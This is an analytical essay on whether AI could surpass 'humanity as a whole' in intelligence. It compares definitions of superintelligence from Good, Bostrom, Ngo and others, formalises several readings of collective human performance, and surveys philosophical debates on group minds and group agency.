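# Whether humanity as a whole can be surpassed in intelligence, and what would count as such a comparison

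## What it would mean for humanity to be surpassed

Intelligence, loosely defined, is the ability to solve problems across many kinds of task. Groups may have it as well as individuals. Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems together, as distinct from the abilities of its members. A superintelligence is a system far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, but definitions differ on whether "humans" means individuals or groups. The difference matters because some well-known people now predict machines more intelligent than all of humanity together, and it is not obvious what would have to happen for such a prediction to come true.

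In a short essay, *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) noted that every invention and scientific theory has had to pass through a human mind, and said that human brainpower is arguably the main limit on how fast civilization develops. If he is right, a supply of brainpower greater than humanity's own would matter a good deal, regardless of who the cleverest individual thinker was.

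### Where the comparison is easy

Some comparisons between people and machines are easy to make. A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more accurately than any clerk. In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½, a year after losing to him by 4 to 2. Programs on ordinary desktop machines won decisively in 2005 and 2006, and today a program on a phone can defeat the strongest human players. Everyone understands what it means to say that a chess engine plays better than the champion, and nobody disputes it, though one may well deny that the engine is intelligent.

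The meaning is clear because four things are in place. Each side has an identifiable contestant, in this case Kasparov rather than Russia or the chess-playing public. Both sides accept the rules of a single task before they start. They agree on a score, with a point for a win and half a point for a draw. They also know the conditions, such as how long each may think and what help each may consult. The clerk and the calculator have the same four: a person and a device, a list of sums, a count of right answers against the clock, and only pencil and paper for the person. A problem with any one of the four can start an argument. After the 1997 match, some people complained that the conditions had favoured the computer, and it probably took the later, clearer wins to make that complaint irrelevant.

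Chess also shows that comparisons become less clear when the sides are groups. From 1986 to 1997, the Aegon tournaments in The Hague set equal numbers of people and programs against each other. In 1990, with fourteen on each side, the people scored 47 points and the programs 37, but a program, HiTech, took first place. In 1997, with fifty on each side, the programs won by 151½ to 148½, but the top scorer was a man, Yona Kosashvili, who won all six of his games while the best program scored 4½ points. The rules of chess don't determine which side was better that year, so someone has to choose whether to compare the sides by total score or by who took first place.

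### What "all of humanity" leaves open

For humanity to compete as one side, it needs a procedure that turns many opinions into one move, and that procedure becomes part of the contestant. In 2025, Chess.com matched the world number one, Magnus Carlsen, against a team it named The World, though the team included fewer than one in 50,000 of the people alive. According to TarjeiJS, in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, the team cast 508,000 votes over six weeks, with advice from five coaches, and forced a draw after 32 moves. On move five, 35% of the voters chose a bishop move that would have lost a piece, and the better move beat it by only 700 votes. If the site had let the strongest coach decide each move, the same people would have formed a different contestant, perhaps a stronger one.

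Whether humanity has been surpassed depends on what "humanity" means. It may mean the best single person, the best person at each task, everyone's thinking added together, or an organized group working on a problem. For example, a person with a calculator can do sums faster than any single clerk, but a thousand clerks who divide a long list of sums among themselves will finish well before one person using a calculator.

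The choice of tasks is just as unsettled. A chess match tests chess, whereas people prove theorems, run hospitals, comfort children and write laws, and nobody has drawn up a list of tasks for comparing humanity with a machine. The choice affects the result because groups and individuals are good at different things. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, pointed out that companies and the scientific community can do things that no individual can, such as designing a new computer chip, which took about 400 engineers at the time. But he denied that such bodies are superintelligences, arguing that they are not intellects and that in many fields they do much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Organized humanity would therefore be harder to surpass on a list weighted toward chip design than on one weighted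 toward quick conversation. The list also tends to change because, as the historian Pamela McCorduck observed in 2004, people stop treating a problem as evidence of intelligence once a machine solves it.

The comparison also depends on what counts as better. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, uses baking as an analogy. One baker may be better than another by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes. Bostrom's book distinguishes forms of superintelligence along similar lines. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all.

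These advantages do not convert into one another at any fixed rate. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. In chess, the result of the game combines all such differences into a single measure. There is no similar result for a species, and no agreement on how many sound, ordinary answers equal one great idea.

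The conditions of the contest matter at least as much, and the most important is how long it lasts. Large organizations react more slowly than the people in them. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a shoplifter stealing chewing gum. An employee can step in at once, but any intelligence the company itself contributes went into its procedures months or years earlier. A one-hour contest would therefore exclude most of what people achieve by organizing, much of which a ten-year contest would include.

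The comparison also depends on which tools people are allowed to use. An article in The Conversation, from about 2013, objected to comparing AI with the unaided brain of an average person. It argued that people have always thought with the help of artefacts, from cave paint and papyrus to the abacus and the telephone, and that AI should therefore be compared with the whole species and its tools, including AI. By that standard, the article concluded, machines would surpass humanity much later. They might never do so if people can use the same machine they are being compared with. But a rule that excludes tools needs a limit, because outperforming a humanity without writing would be a weak test.

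### The machines in question

Most of the leading AI systems today are large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text and other data, first to predict what comes next and then to follow instructions and carry out work. Many act as agents, using software tools to work through a long series of steps towards a goal on their own. Training produces a very large file of numbers, which a company can load onto as many computers as it can pay for. Many copies of one model can therefore run at once, on separate jobs or together on the same one, which is impossible with a gifted person. This makes the machine side of the comparison uncertain too, since "AI" may refer to one copy, to all the copies of one model, or to every system in the world.

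### Four claims about being surpassed

In 1951, Alan Turing considered what would follow if machines came to think more intelligently than people. Even if people could still switch the machines off, he wrote, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled" (quoted in Wilks, 2019). He did not define what would humble us. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

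Good's definition requires the machine to outdo every person at every intellectual activity, so it must beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best novelist at writing novels. The comparison is with each person individually, so a single machine could meet the definition regardless of how many people there are or what two of them could do together. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* includes his forecast that someone would more probably than not build such a machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen. He acknowledged that the machines of his own day were ahead of people only in the speed and accuracy of routine calculation, and he gave people the advantage in imagination.

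Bostrom's definitions are similar but looser. In 1998 Bostrom required an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from dealing with other people to making original contributions to science. In the 2014 book, the usual reference, a superintelligence has to surpass by a wide margin "the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". "Humans" here could mean the best individuals, as in 1998, typical people, or people working together with everything they have built. These readings set very different standards for superintelligence.

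Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, was more explicit about whom he meant. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he said at Davos in January 2026 that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and would be no later than 2027. He said it would be "smarter than all of humanity collectively" "probably by 2030 or 2031". Musk evidently takes these to be different achievements, but he did not explain what the second adds to the first, and he proposed no test for either. Later accounts altered the claim slightly. *Live from Davos 2026* (Markovitz, Chhabria and colleagues, 2026), the Forum's own live blog, kept only the earlier year, 2030. Firstpost's *Elon Musk warns AI could become smarter than humans* (2026) replaced "collectively" with "combined", which changes the meaning because "combined" suggests adding people up, while "collectively" suggests people acting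 together.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. "If we are right", he said, by the end of 2028 data centres could hold "more of the world's intellectual capacity" than lies outside them, according to The Tribune's *India's leadership in Sovereign AI great to watch* (2026). Outlook Business reported that he conceded such projections could be wrong, but thought that they "bear serious consideration".

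Altman's claim compares the total intellectual capacity inside data centres with the total outside them, so it could be true even if no machine were smarter than any person. Angelo (2026), in *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI*, interpreted it as a prediction that AI would surpass the intelligence of most humans, which is a much weaker claim than Good's and is not what Altman said. When Altman repeated the prediction in March, Fortune (2026) described it as machine capacity in data centres overtaking human capacity outside them, and likened it to a warning from OpenAI's rival Anthropic about clusters of chips with the brainpower of 50 million Nobel laureates. But Altman's original sentence did not limit the outside capacity to humans, so computers outside data centres would count too. Whether his prediction comes true depends on how one measures intellectual capacity,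 and he did not specify a unit.

He has also used other standards. In September 2025, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported, he said that AI would start to feel like superintelligence to him once it could make scientific discoveries "that humans cannot make on their own". In New Delhi he also spoke of a system that would run a major company better than any executive, himself included. Within five months, he had compared AI with what people can discover unaided, the best individual in a particular job, and half of the world's thinking capacity.

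### How the claims come apart

It is easy to describe a world in which one of these claims is true and another false. Suppose that companies fill their data centres with an immense number of copies of a model about as able as a competent office worker. By some reasonable ways of counting, most of the world's intellectual capacity would then be inside data centres, as Altman predicted. Good's machine would still not exist, because no copy could match a first-rate mathematician at mathematics. (The copies might do better as a team, but that would have to be shown.)

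Suppose instead that one laboratory has a machine that far outdoes every expert in the expert's own subject, but is so expensive that the laboratory can run only one copy. The machine would satisfy Good's definition and Bostrom's 1998 definition, and it is what Musk expected by 2027 at the latest. Humans would still do almost all the world's thinking. A few billion people working on different problems at the same time might well get more done in a year than the machine, and then one could reasonably say that humanity collectively was still ahead.

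Musk's two predictions may not come true in the order he gave, because a humanity that decides badly could be easier to beat than some of the people in it. The order would have to hold if a group could always hand a task to its best member. The group would then do at least as well as that member, so a machine that beat the group at every task would also beat each person in it. But a group has to find its best member and then listen, and on the fifth move against Carlsen, a team with a grandmaster among its coaches came within 700 votes of giving away a piece.

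Altman's test, which asks for discoveries that humans cannot make on their own, is even less tied to general ability. A system built for one branch of chemistry might pass it and be useless at everything else. Such a system would not meet Good's or Bostrom's definition, and it would barely change the world's balance of intellectual capacity.

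## Four ways to read "humanity as a whole"

Musk, Altman and Good each compare the machine with a different version of humanity, and some notation makes the differences exact. Suppose $N$ people attempt $K$ tasks, and let $s_{ik}$ be person $i$'s score on task $k$. The formulas assume for now that all tasks are scored on a common scale, though whether real tasks have one is a hard question. The human side of the comparison can then be any of four quantities.

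The best individual is the one person with the highest average score, who stands for humanity even on the tasks they do badly:

$$\max_i \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_{ik}$$

Best at each task is a list of champions. It takes the highest score that anyone reaches on each task and averages those scores:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_i \; s_{ik}$$

Total capacity adds people up instead of picking any of them out. If $c_i$ is the amount of thinking that person $i$ does in a year, in whatever unit one has chosen, it is

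$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i$$

An organized group is $n$ people working together for time $t$. If $g_k(S,t)$ is the score that a group $S$ reaches on task $k$ in that time, humanity's score on the task is that of the best group of $n$ people:

$$\max_{|S|=n} \; g_k(S,t)$$

The champions' average can never be lower than the best individual's, because whoever is best at a task scores at least as well on it as anyone else. The two are equal only if one person is best at everything. Total capacity is an amount of work rather than a level of performance. It also differs from what an organized group can do, as two examples from AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* show. Ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one, while a hospital can treat many more kinds of illness than any one person who works there. Hiring more therapists adds to total capacity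 but doesn't help a patient who needs an operation.

Good's definition compares the machine with the best person at each task, and Altman's prediction concerns total capacity. By "collectively", Musk probably means an organized group. Other people switch readings within a sentence. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described superintelligence as "better at every cognitive task than any human, likely every human combined". The first half compares the machine with champions, and the second could mean a sum or a team.

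*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) calls for a system that can adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do". This also sounds like a list of champions, except that the system may start out worse than the champion as long as it can learn to be better. The paper treats adaptation time as the main measure and objects to using human performance as the standard at all.

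### Three people and a machine

An example shows how much depends on the choice of reading. A statistician, a chemist, a lawyer and a machine each take exams in statistics, chemistry and law, scored by the percentage of questions answered correctly. There is also a project, such as an application to sell a new pesticide, with statistical, chemical and legal parts. We assume that the application is only as good as its weakest part.

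| | Statistics | Chemistry | Law | Exam average | Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 90 | 40 | 40 | 56.7 | 40 |
| Chemist | 40 | 90 | 40 | 56.7 | 40 |
| Lawyer | 40 | 40 | 90 | 56.7 | 40 |
| Best at each task | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 40 |
| The three as a perfect team | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Machine | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The machine scores 70 on the exams, which is higher than every individual's 56.7 but lower than the champions' 90. Two people can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether the machine has surpassed the humans.

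On the project, the machine beats the individual champion but not the team. Anyone who does the project alone is held back by their two weak subjects, so the best person scores only 40. Three people working together can each take the part they are good at and reach 90. A real team would lose some points in passing work from one person to another, but it would stay ahead of the machine as long as it lost fewer than 20.

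Whether the machine is ahead of the champions overall therefore depends on the mix of tasks. If all are exams, the champions win easily. If more than two in five are projects of this kind, the champions' average falls below 70 and the machine leads. The perfect team leads on any mix.

To compare total capacity, we need a rate of work. Suppose each person and each copy of the machine attempts 300 questions a day. If the people divide their time evenly among the three subjects, each gives 170 correct answers a day, for a total of 510. One copy of the machine gives 210, so three copies give 630 and outperform the people. But if each person answers questions only in their own subject, they give 270 correct answers each, or 810 in total, and the machine needs a fourth copy to overtake them. The result therefore depends on how the people divide the work. A hundred copies would give 21,000 correct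 answers a day, but they might still score no better than 70 on the project, because every copy has the same weaknesses.

### Champions who never have to be found

Computer scientists routinely compare the best individual program with the best program for each task. In algorithm selection, researchers take several programs for the same kind of problem and try to predict which will do best on each new instance. *ASlib* (2015), a library of benchmarks for this work, uses two baselines whose formulas match the ones above. The single best solver is the program with the best total over all the instances. The virtual best solver is whichever program does best on each instance.

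Only the single best solver is an actual program. The virtual best solver makes perfect choices "without any overhead", according to *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (2018), whereas a real selector has to spend time examining the problem and may then choose badly. The competitions scored each entry on a scale from 1 for the single best solver to 0 for the virtual best. The machine in the example would get 0.6 for its exams, because it covered two fifths of the distance from the best individual to the champions.

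*Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018), a survey of the field, treats the virtual best solver as a limit on what any realistic selector could achieve. According to the survey, choosing a program case by case should bring large gains when the programs have complementary strengths and easily obtained information shows which one to choose. Human strengths are extremely complementary, so the best person at each task, taken together, must far outperform the best single individual. But it would be hard to find out who in the world is best at each of thousands of tasks, because most people have never tried most of them.

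The ideal score is still useful, and researchers use it all the time. *Partition Scores Are Not System Scores* (2026) includes an audit of the literature, which found that such scores are the standard object of comparison in four neighbouring areas of research. They should not be read as system scores, however, which is the point of the paper's title.

A 2025 competition produced the same ambiguity with real people. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes how Epoch AI, an organization that tracks AI progress, gathered about forty strong mathematics students and specialists at MIT. They formed eight teams of four or five. Each team had four and a half hours for 23 problems from a very hard benchmark, with internet access but no generative AI.

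The average team solved 19% of the problems. OpenAI's o4-mini-medium, then the leading system on the benchmark, solved 22%, and the best team solved 26%, which was one problem more than the model. Together, the teams solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one team solved. The same afternoon's results could therefore be reported as a win for the model over the average team, a narrow loss to the best team or a heavy loss to all the teams combined. Later models have scored far above all of these figures.

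Epoch AI thought the 35% figure was too generous to the humans, because it counted eight human attempts at each problem and only one by the model. Submitting a single set of answers that scored 35% would also have required knowing which team to trust on each problem. Epoch AI thought the 19% figure was somewhat unfair to the humans, because no team had specialists in all four advanced subjects. It estimated human performance in the competition at 20–30%, a range that includes the model's score.

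### What groups achieve and what they could achieve

The formula for an organized group hides a choice, since the same people can do well or badly depending on how they work together. *Superminds Test* (2026), a study of large societies of AI agents, puts this into its definition of collective intelligence:

$$g(f_1, \dots, f_n, \mathcal{I}) \;>\; \max_i f_i(x)$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is what member $i$ produces alone when given the problem $x$, and $g$ is what the group produces. The extra term $\mathcal{I}$ is the interaction structure, meaning who exchanges what with whom. A group has collective intelligence if its result is better than its best member's. Adding or improving members does not guarantee this. Agents who never read one another's work remain separate agents, however able each one is, so eight billion people who never communicated would have an enormous total capacity but no ability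 as a group.

The organized group's score can mean either what people achieve with the interaction structure they actually use or what they could achieve with the best structure imaginable. The second can't be lower than the first, or than the best member's score, because an ideal group could always give that member the job.

The 1999 chess game between Kasparov and a World team illustrates the difference. More than 50,000 people took part, voting on each move with advice from several young experts. With seven pieces left on the board, the position was a draw if both sides played correctly. On move 54, one of the experts, Étienne Bacrot, recommended a queen move that would have kept the draw. The voters instead chose a pawn move suggested by another expert, Irina Krush, whose advice they had followed for most of the game. That move lost the game, although the same people might have drawn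 under a different voting rule.

What a company does is also a poor guide to the best that the people in and around it could do. One reader commented on the AI Impacts article that a company's share price often jumps as soon as it dismisses its chief executive or abandons some other mistake that many people in the market had recognized for years. The reader concluded that companies are not superintelligences. Someone replied that companies do fall short of the best human institutions, but that this kind of efficiency is relative, so one institution can have it in comparison with another.

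Three of the readings have a fixed order if the group is ideal and may leave some members idle. The group does at least as well as the best person at each task, and those people do at least as well on average as the best single individual.

### Definitions that use groups

Bostrom's 2014 book defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. "Current" refers to the early twenty-first century. Bostrom adds that humanity's collective intelligence has grown so much that today's level might approach superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago. According to the chapter summary in *Superintelligence 5*, a collective can improve by gaining members or by organizing them better. A later humanity could therefore become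 a collective superintelligence without building a separate one.

Fixing the date has the advantage that the threshold doesn't move while people are trying to reach it. But a machine built in 2100 might far exceed everything that people could do in 2014 and still fall well short of the people of 2100. Finding out whether humanity will be able to keep up with its machines requires comparing them with the people alive at the same time.

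The human side of Bostrom's comparison consists of existing systems, such as companies and the scientific community, working as well or as badly as they do now. One can observe these, at least in principle. The definition's weak point is the word "vastly", which it doesn't quantify.

In 2023, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a numerical scale, starting with time. He defined a t-AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system that, on most cognitive tasks, beats most human experts who have time $t$ to do them. A one-second AGI has to recognize objects in pictures and judge whether sentences are grammatical. A one-hour AGI has to sit exams and write short articles, and a one-month AGI has to found a company or make new scientific discoveries. Ngo chose experts because ordinary people have so little experience of most tasks that beating them at, say, programming would mean nothing.

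He then added people. A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of $n$ humans working together on tasks for time $t$. In the notation used above, the machine's score $M_k$ on a task must satisfy

$$M_k \;>\; \max_{|S|=n} g_k(S,t)$$

When $n$ is 1, the groups are single people, and the human side is the best person at each task. As $n$ grows, the human side becomes the best team of $n$ people at each task. When Ngo thinks of superintelligence, he usually has in mind a (one year, eight billion)-AGI. The only group of that size is everybody, so the only remaining choice is how to organize them.

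Ngo deliberately did not specify in his scale how many copies of the AI may run or for how long. He expected that a system able to do a task at all would almost always need only a negligible share of the world's computing power. If he is wrong, two people could apply his definition to the same model and disagree because one allowed it a single copy and the other allowed it a million.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, uses a much smaller group. It requires an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to exceed large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. Its example is a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly the size of a large corporation or a whole specialized research field, who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. The system should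 also be at least ten times as fast, and it may consist of millions of instances of one model.

Genewein and colleagues idealize the human collective. They define it in a footnote as the best that a large, well-coordinated group, recruited from the entire population, could hypothetically achieve, whether through its best individual or a team of the optimal size. They also consider a system that performs at expert level, but no higher, across a broad set of tasks, and say that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence too, somewhere between AGI and their ASI. Such a system would be far ahead of the best individual overall, because nobody is an expert in everything, but it would not be ahead of the best people at each task.

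Ngo's threshold involves 16,000 times as much labour. Eight billion people working for a year supply eight billion person-years, while 50,000 experts working for ten years supply 500,000. But a system could meet either threshold without meeting the other. In some research, each experiment depends on the result of the one before, so extra people can't do next year's experiment this year. On a problem like that, 50,000 experts might get further in ten years than the whole world would in one.

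Genewein and colleagues also consider defining an ASI by "human obsolescence", meaning that the system does virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of humans. The test is whether people still add anything, not whether they would lose. In the pesticide example, the machine scores 70 alone and could reach 90 with the three specialists, so they are not obsolete. A machine that scored 95 in every subject would beat the specialists at everything, but they might still improve its work by catching some of its mistakes. Genewein and colleagues reject the definition partly because it sets a higher bar, perhaps much higher. They also think it is misleading, since even such a system would still need people to direct it toward results that people find worthwhile.

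### A test against expert teams

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, tried to make the comparison something one could run. He sorts tasks into families and compares the AI system with an ensemble of human experts on each family $F$, using a standardized margin:

$$m(F) = \frac{q_A(F) - q_H(F)}{\sigma_\Delta(F)}, \qquad \sigma_\Delta(F) = \frac{\mathrm{sd}(\text{differences on single tasks})}{\sqrt{|F|}}$$

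The top of the first fraction is the system's average quality minus the experts' average quality. The bottom is the standard error of that lead, which is the spread of the task-by-task differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks. Superintelligence requires a margin at or above a threshold, such as 2, in every family. Chojecki acknowledges that this makes a separate requirement of 95% coverage redundant. Five further conditions cover matters such as cost and the rate at which the system improves itself.

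Dividing the lead by its standard error mostly measures how sure one can be that a lead exists, rather than how large it is. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 100 and that the differences on single tasks have a standard deviation of 10 points. In a family of five tasks, the smallest the scheme allows, the system needs a lead of about nine points to reach a margin of 2. In a family of 400 tasks, it needs only one point. A tester could therefore turn a trivial lead into a "superhuman" one by adding more questions of the same kind. Nearly everyone who defines superintelligence means a system that is far better, but the formula as it stands can't distinguish far better from slightly better. Requiring a minimum lead as well would easily fix this.

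The human side of the comparison is also loosely defined. The formula doesn't include the number of experts or the time they have, though both could be fixed when setting up the test. Chojecki also allows "best-in-class automated baselines" to replace the experts. A system could then count as superintelligent after beating only other programs, which would not show how it compares with humanity. Still, researchers can hire a team of experts and give it a set of tasks, which they can't do with Ngo's eight billion people.

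### Replacing a baseline that nobody can observe

Eight billion people have never worked together on one task, so nobody knows how well they would do. *From AGI to ASI* describes a smaller group, tens of thousands of experts working for ten years with 2010 computers, but that group is also hypothetical and would be difficult to assemble now.

If "humanity as a whole" means an ideal group, an actual team's results are only a lower limit on what the best-organized humanity could achieve. A machine that loses to the team has certainly not surpassed that humanity, but a win usually can't establish that it has, because a larger or better-run team might still have beaten it.

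A few tasks are exceptions because they have a known ceiling. Programs have worked out the correct result of every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, including the one the World team lost to Kasparov. Eight billion people with a year to think could at best play such a position as well as the programs do. Most tasks people care about, like curing a disease or writing a constitution, have no known ceiling.

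For those tasks, the usual substitute is a small group, most clearly in forecasting research. According to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), recent studies define "superforecaster" level as the pooled predictions of several expert forecasters. In one of these studies, each person answered 20 questions drawn at random from a set of 200, and the researchers combined the answers. The forecasting platform Metaculus has compared groups of about ten experts with an ensemble of the best AI systems on around 100 questions. These baselines come from actual forecasts, and anyone can repeat them.

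Pooling separate answers, however, leaves out most of what makes groups useful. The forecasters in such a pool don't need to divide up a problem or build on one another's work. Eight billion people is also 800 million times as many as ten, too big a jump to extend a trend across with any confidence. Showing that a machine beats ten pooled experts is useful, but it is far from showing that the machine beats what Musk calls "all of humanity collectively".

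Combining the results of separate teams, as Epoch AI did to get its 35%, covers more people and more kinds of knowledge. But selecting the right answers afterwards makes the score too high, while leaving out what the teams might have solved together makes it too low.

The remaining substitute is the historical record. A research field's failure to solve a problem after decades of work is some evidence of what a large group can't do in that time. It is the only evidence available at anything like the scale that Ngo or Genewein and colleagues have in mind, but the conditions aren't controlled. The members of a field compete, retire and work on other things, and a problem may have stayed open because hardly anyone was trying to solve it.

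## Whether humanity is the kind of thing that can be intelligent

Every formula for humanity's score rests on the assumption that a group can be good at thinking. One might object that only people think, and that calling humanity intelligent is a loose way of calling people intelligent. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle described a visitor who looks round the colleges, libraries and laboratories of Oxford and then asks to see the university. Ryle called this a category mistake. The visitor expects one more building, but the university is the way all those parts work together. Someone who asks whether a machine that is smarter than every person is also smarter than humanity may be making the same mistake, by treating humanity as one more thinker.

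The objection doesn't rule out that humanity is intelligent. Oxford University exists and awards degrees, which no library does, even though the university isn't a building. Humanity might likewise do intelligent things without being a thinker of the same kind as its members. Whether that is enough depends on whether intelligence requires only solving problems or also having beliefs and goals of one's own. Conscious experience is a separate matter, since a pocket calculator solves problems and presumably feels nothing.

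### Minds with people as parts

Philosophers who take group minds seriously often start from functionalism, the view that what makes something a mental state is what causes it and what behaviour and other mental states it causes. Ned Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) illustrates the idea with a two-state machine that sells Coke for ten cents. In state 1, a dime buys a Coke, while a nickel produces nothing and moves the machine to state 2. In state 2, a nickel buys a Coke, a dime buys a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to state 1. Anything that follows these rules has these states, whether it is made of gears, transistors or clerks passing notes. No functionalist thinks that the machine wants money, but if wanting is a state of this general sort in a vastly more complicated system, the parts of that system could in principle be people.

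In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described a real system with people as parts, the navigation team of a US Navy ship. When the ship was near land, the team worked out its position every few minutes. Sailors on either side of the ship sighted landmarks and reported their bearings, another sailor recorded them in a log, and a plotter drew the lines on a chart to see where they crossed. The sailors taking the bearings didn't need to know how to plot. Hutchins argued that the crew and its instruments together did the computing, and that one could study this larger system much as psychologists study a person.

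*Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* argues, however, that people can pool their knowledge and skills on a task without the group itself thinking. For the group to think, it would need states whose meaning doesn't come from the people who interpret them. By that standard, the sailors do all the thinking when the crew finds the ship's position, because the numbers in the ship's log mean something only to the sailors who read them.

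Bryce Huebner's *Macrocognition* (2013) defends group minds by questioning how much they differ from individual minds. In the brain, many specialized systems pass results to one another, and none of them understands very much or does the thinking alone. Huebner argues that some groups work similarly enough to have mental states too. The argument is much stronger for groups like the ship's crew, whose members have narrow, interlocking jobs, than for a crowd.

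### A court that disagrees with its judges

Christian List and Philip Pettit base their case on agency instead. In *Group Agency* (2011), they count something as an agent if it represents how things are, has goals, and acts on its representations to pursue those goals. A company with a board, accounts and a strategy seems to qualify. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), Pettit answered the objection that "the company believes" is only shorthand for what most of its directors believe. His answer used a puzzle that legal scholars had found in how courts vote.

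Three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for an injury. Under the law, the defendant is liable only if their negligence caused the harm and they owed the victim a duty of care.

| | Caused the harm? | Duty of care? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent with the law, but the majority's are not. If the judges vote only on liability, they find the defendant not liable by two votes to one. If they vote on the two issues and then apply the law, they find the defendant liable. This happens because a different majority decides each issue, and only Judge C belongs to both.

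A group's reasoning can even lead to a conclusion that every member rejects. In another of Pettit's examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the equipment is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the plan. But each condition has the support of the other two workers. A chairperson who took a vote on each condition and drew the logical conclusion would commit the group to giving up the pay rise.

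Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. A group can always follow its members' majority views, at the risk of contradicting itself, or it can insist on consistency and sometimes overrule the majority. The choice is hard to avoid, because a group that settles questions one at a time will eventually reach one that its earlier decisions have already answered. Pettit argues that groups with a purpose tend to choose consistency. Their judgments can then differ from their members' majority views. He thinks this gives them minds of their own, though he denies that they have any collective consciousness.

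*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tested this argument empirically and found no such break between the attitudes of groups and those of their members. It concludes that the dilemma concerns how to design institutions, not what kinds of minds exist. People can also manipulate the procedure. If the court votes issue by issue, Judge A can free the defendant by falsely denying that the negligence caused the harm. Judge A's motives, rather than anything the court believes, would then explain the verdict.

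On either view, what the judges conclude as a group depends on the voting rule, as the World team's moves did in chess.

### Whether a nation could have experiences

Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, goes much further than Pettit. He addresses materialists, who think that people are conscious because of the way their matter is organized. Most materialists accept that rabbits are conscious. Schwitzgebel argues that they should also accept consciousness in aliens who behave as we do but have very different insides. He imagines squid-like creatures that think with a thousand detachable limbs, which communicate by light signals. He also imagines aliens who resemble woolly mammoths, converse very well and appreciate Shakespeare, but have ten million insects in place of neurons, none of which knows who Shakespeare was.

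If such aliens are conscious, then a conscious being can have gaps between its parts, and the parts can be animals. If rabbits are conscious, it doesn't need to be very clever either. Schwitzgebel then argues that the United States has what materialists usually ask for. It responds to threats, pursues goals, keeps track of its own condition through bodies such as the Census Bureau, and speaks for itself to other countries. He also makes a rough count of its internal connections. A brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons with about $10^3$ connections each, or $10^{14}$ in all. The United States has about $3 \times 10^8$ people, and a human eye has about $10^8$ light-sensitive cells. If one three-hundredth of what those cells take in counts as information from other people, the country has as many connections as a brain:

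$$\frac{(3 \times 10^{8}) \times 10^{8}}{300} = 10^{14}$$

Schwitzgebel acknowledges that the amount of information exchanged isn't enough to make his case, since a huge computer download could move just as much. His argument has to depend on how the exchange is organized. He is unsure whether he has shown that the country is conscious or only that materialists need a better theory.

Block had used a similar example to reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose that each of a billion people in China has a two-way radio and follows one simple rule. Together they operate an artificial body for an hour, and their rules make the whole system work exactly as your mind does. A functionalist has to say that the system has your mental states, including your pains. Block thinks this is absurd and that functionalism therefore attributes minds to too many things. He concedes that such intuitions are fallible,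 and that a brain doesn't look like something that would have feelings either, though we know that it does.

Some philosophers have tried to keep functionalism but deny that groups are conscious by adding a rule. Hilary Putnam stipulated that a creature that feels pain can't consist of parts that could each feel pain. Block replied with a story about tiny people who fly spaceships the size of electrons and protons, imitating ordinary matter so well that you could eat and breathe it. After a few years your body would consist largely of their ships, and it is hard to believe that you would have stopped feeling pain. Kammerer (2015) defended a more refined principle in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*. Schwitzgebel objected in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that it seems ad hoc and might not exclude existing groups.

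One can compare problem-solving without settling any of this. Block's radio network behaves exactly as you would, so given enough time it would pass any exam you would pass, whatever else it may lack. His example also shows how badly a group can use its members, since a billion people organized this way are no more capable than one person and would probably be much slower.

### What a group mind would explain

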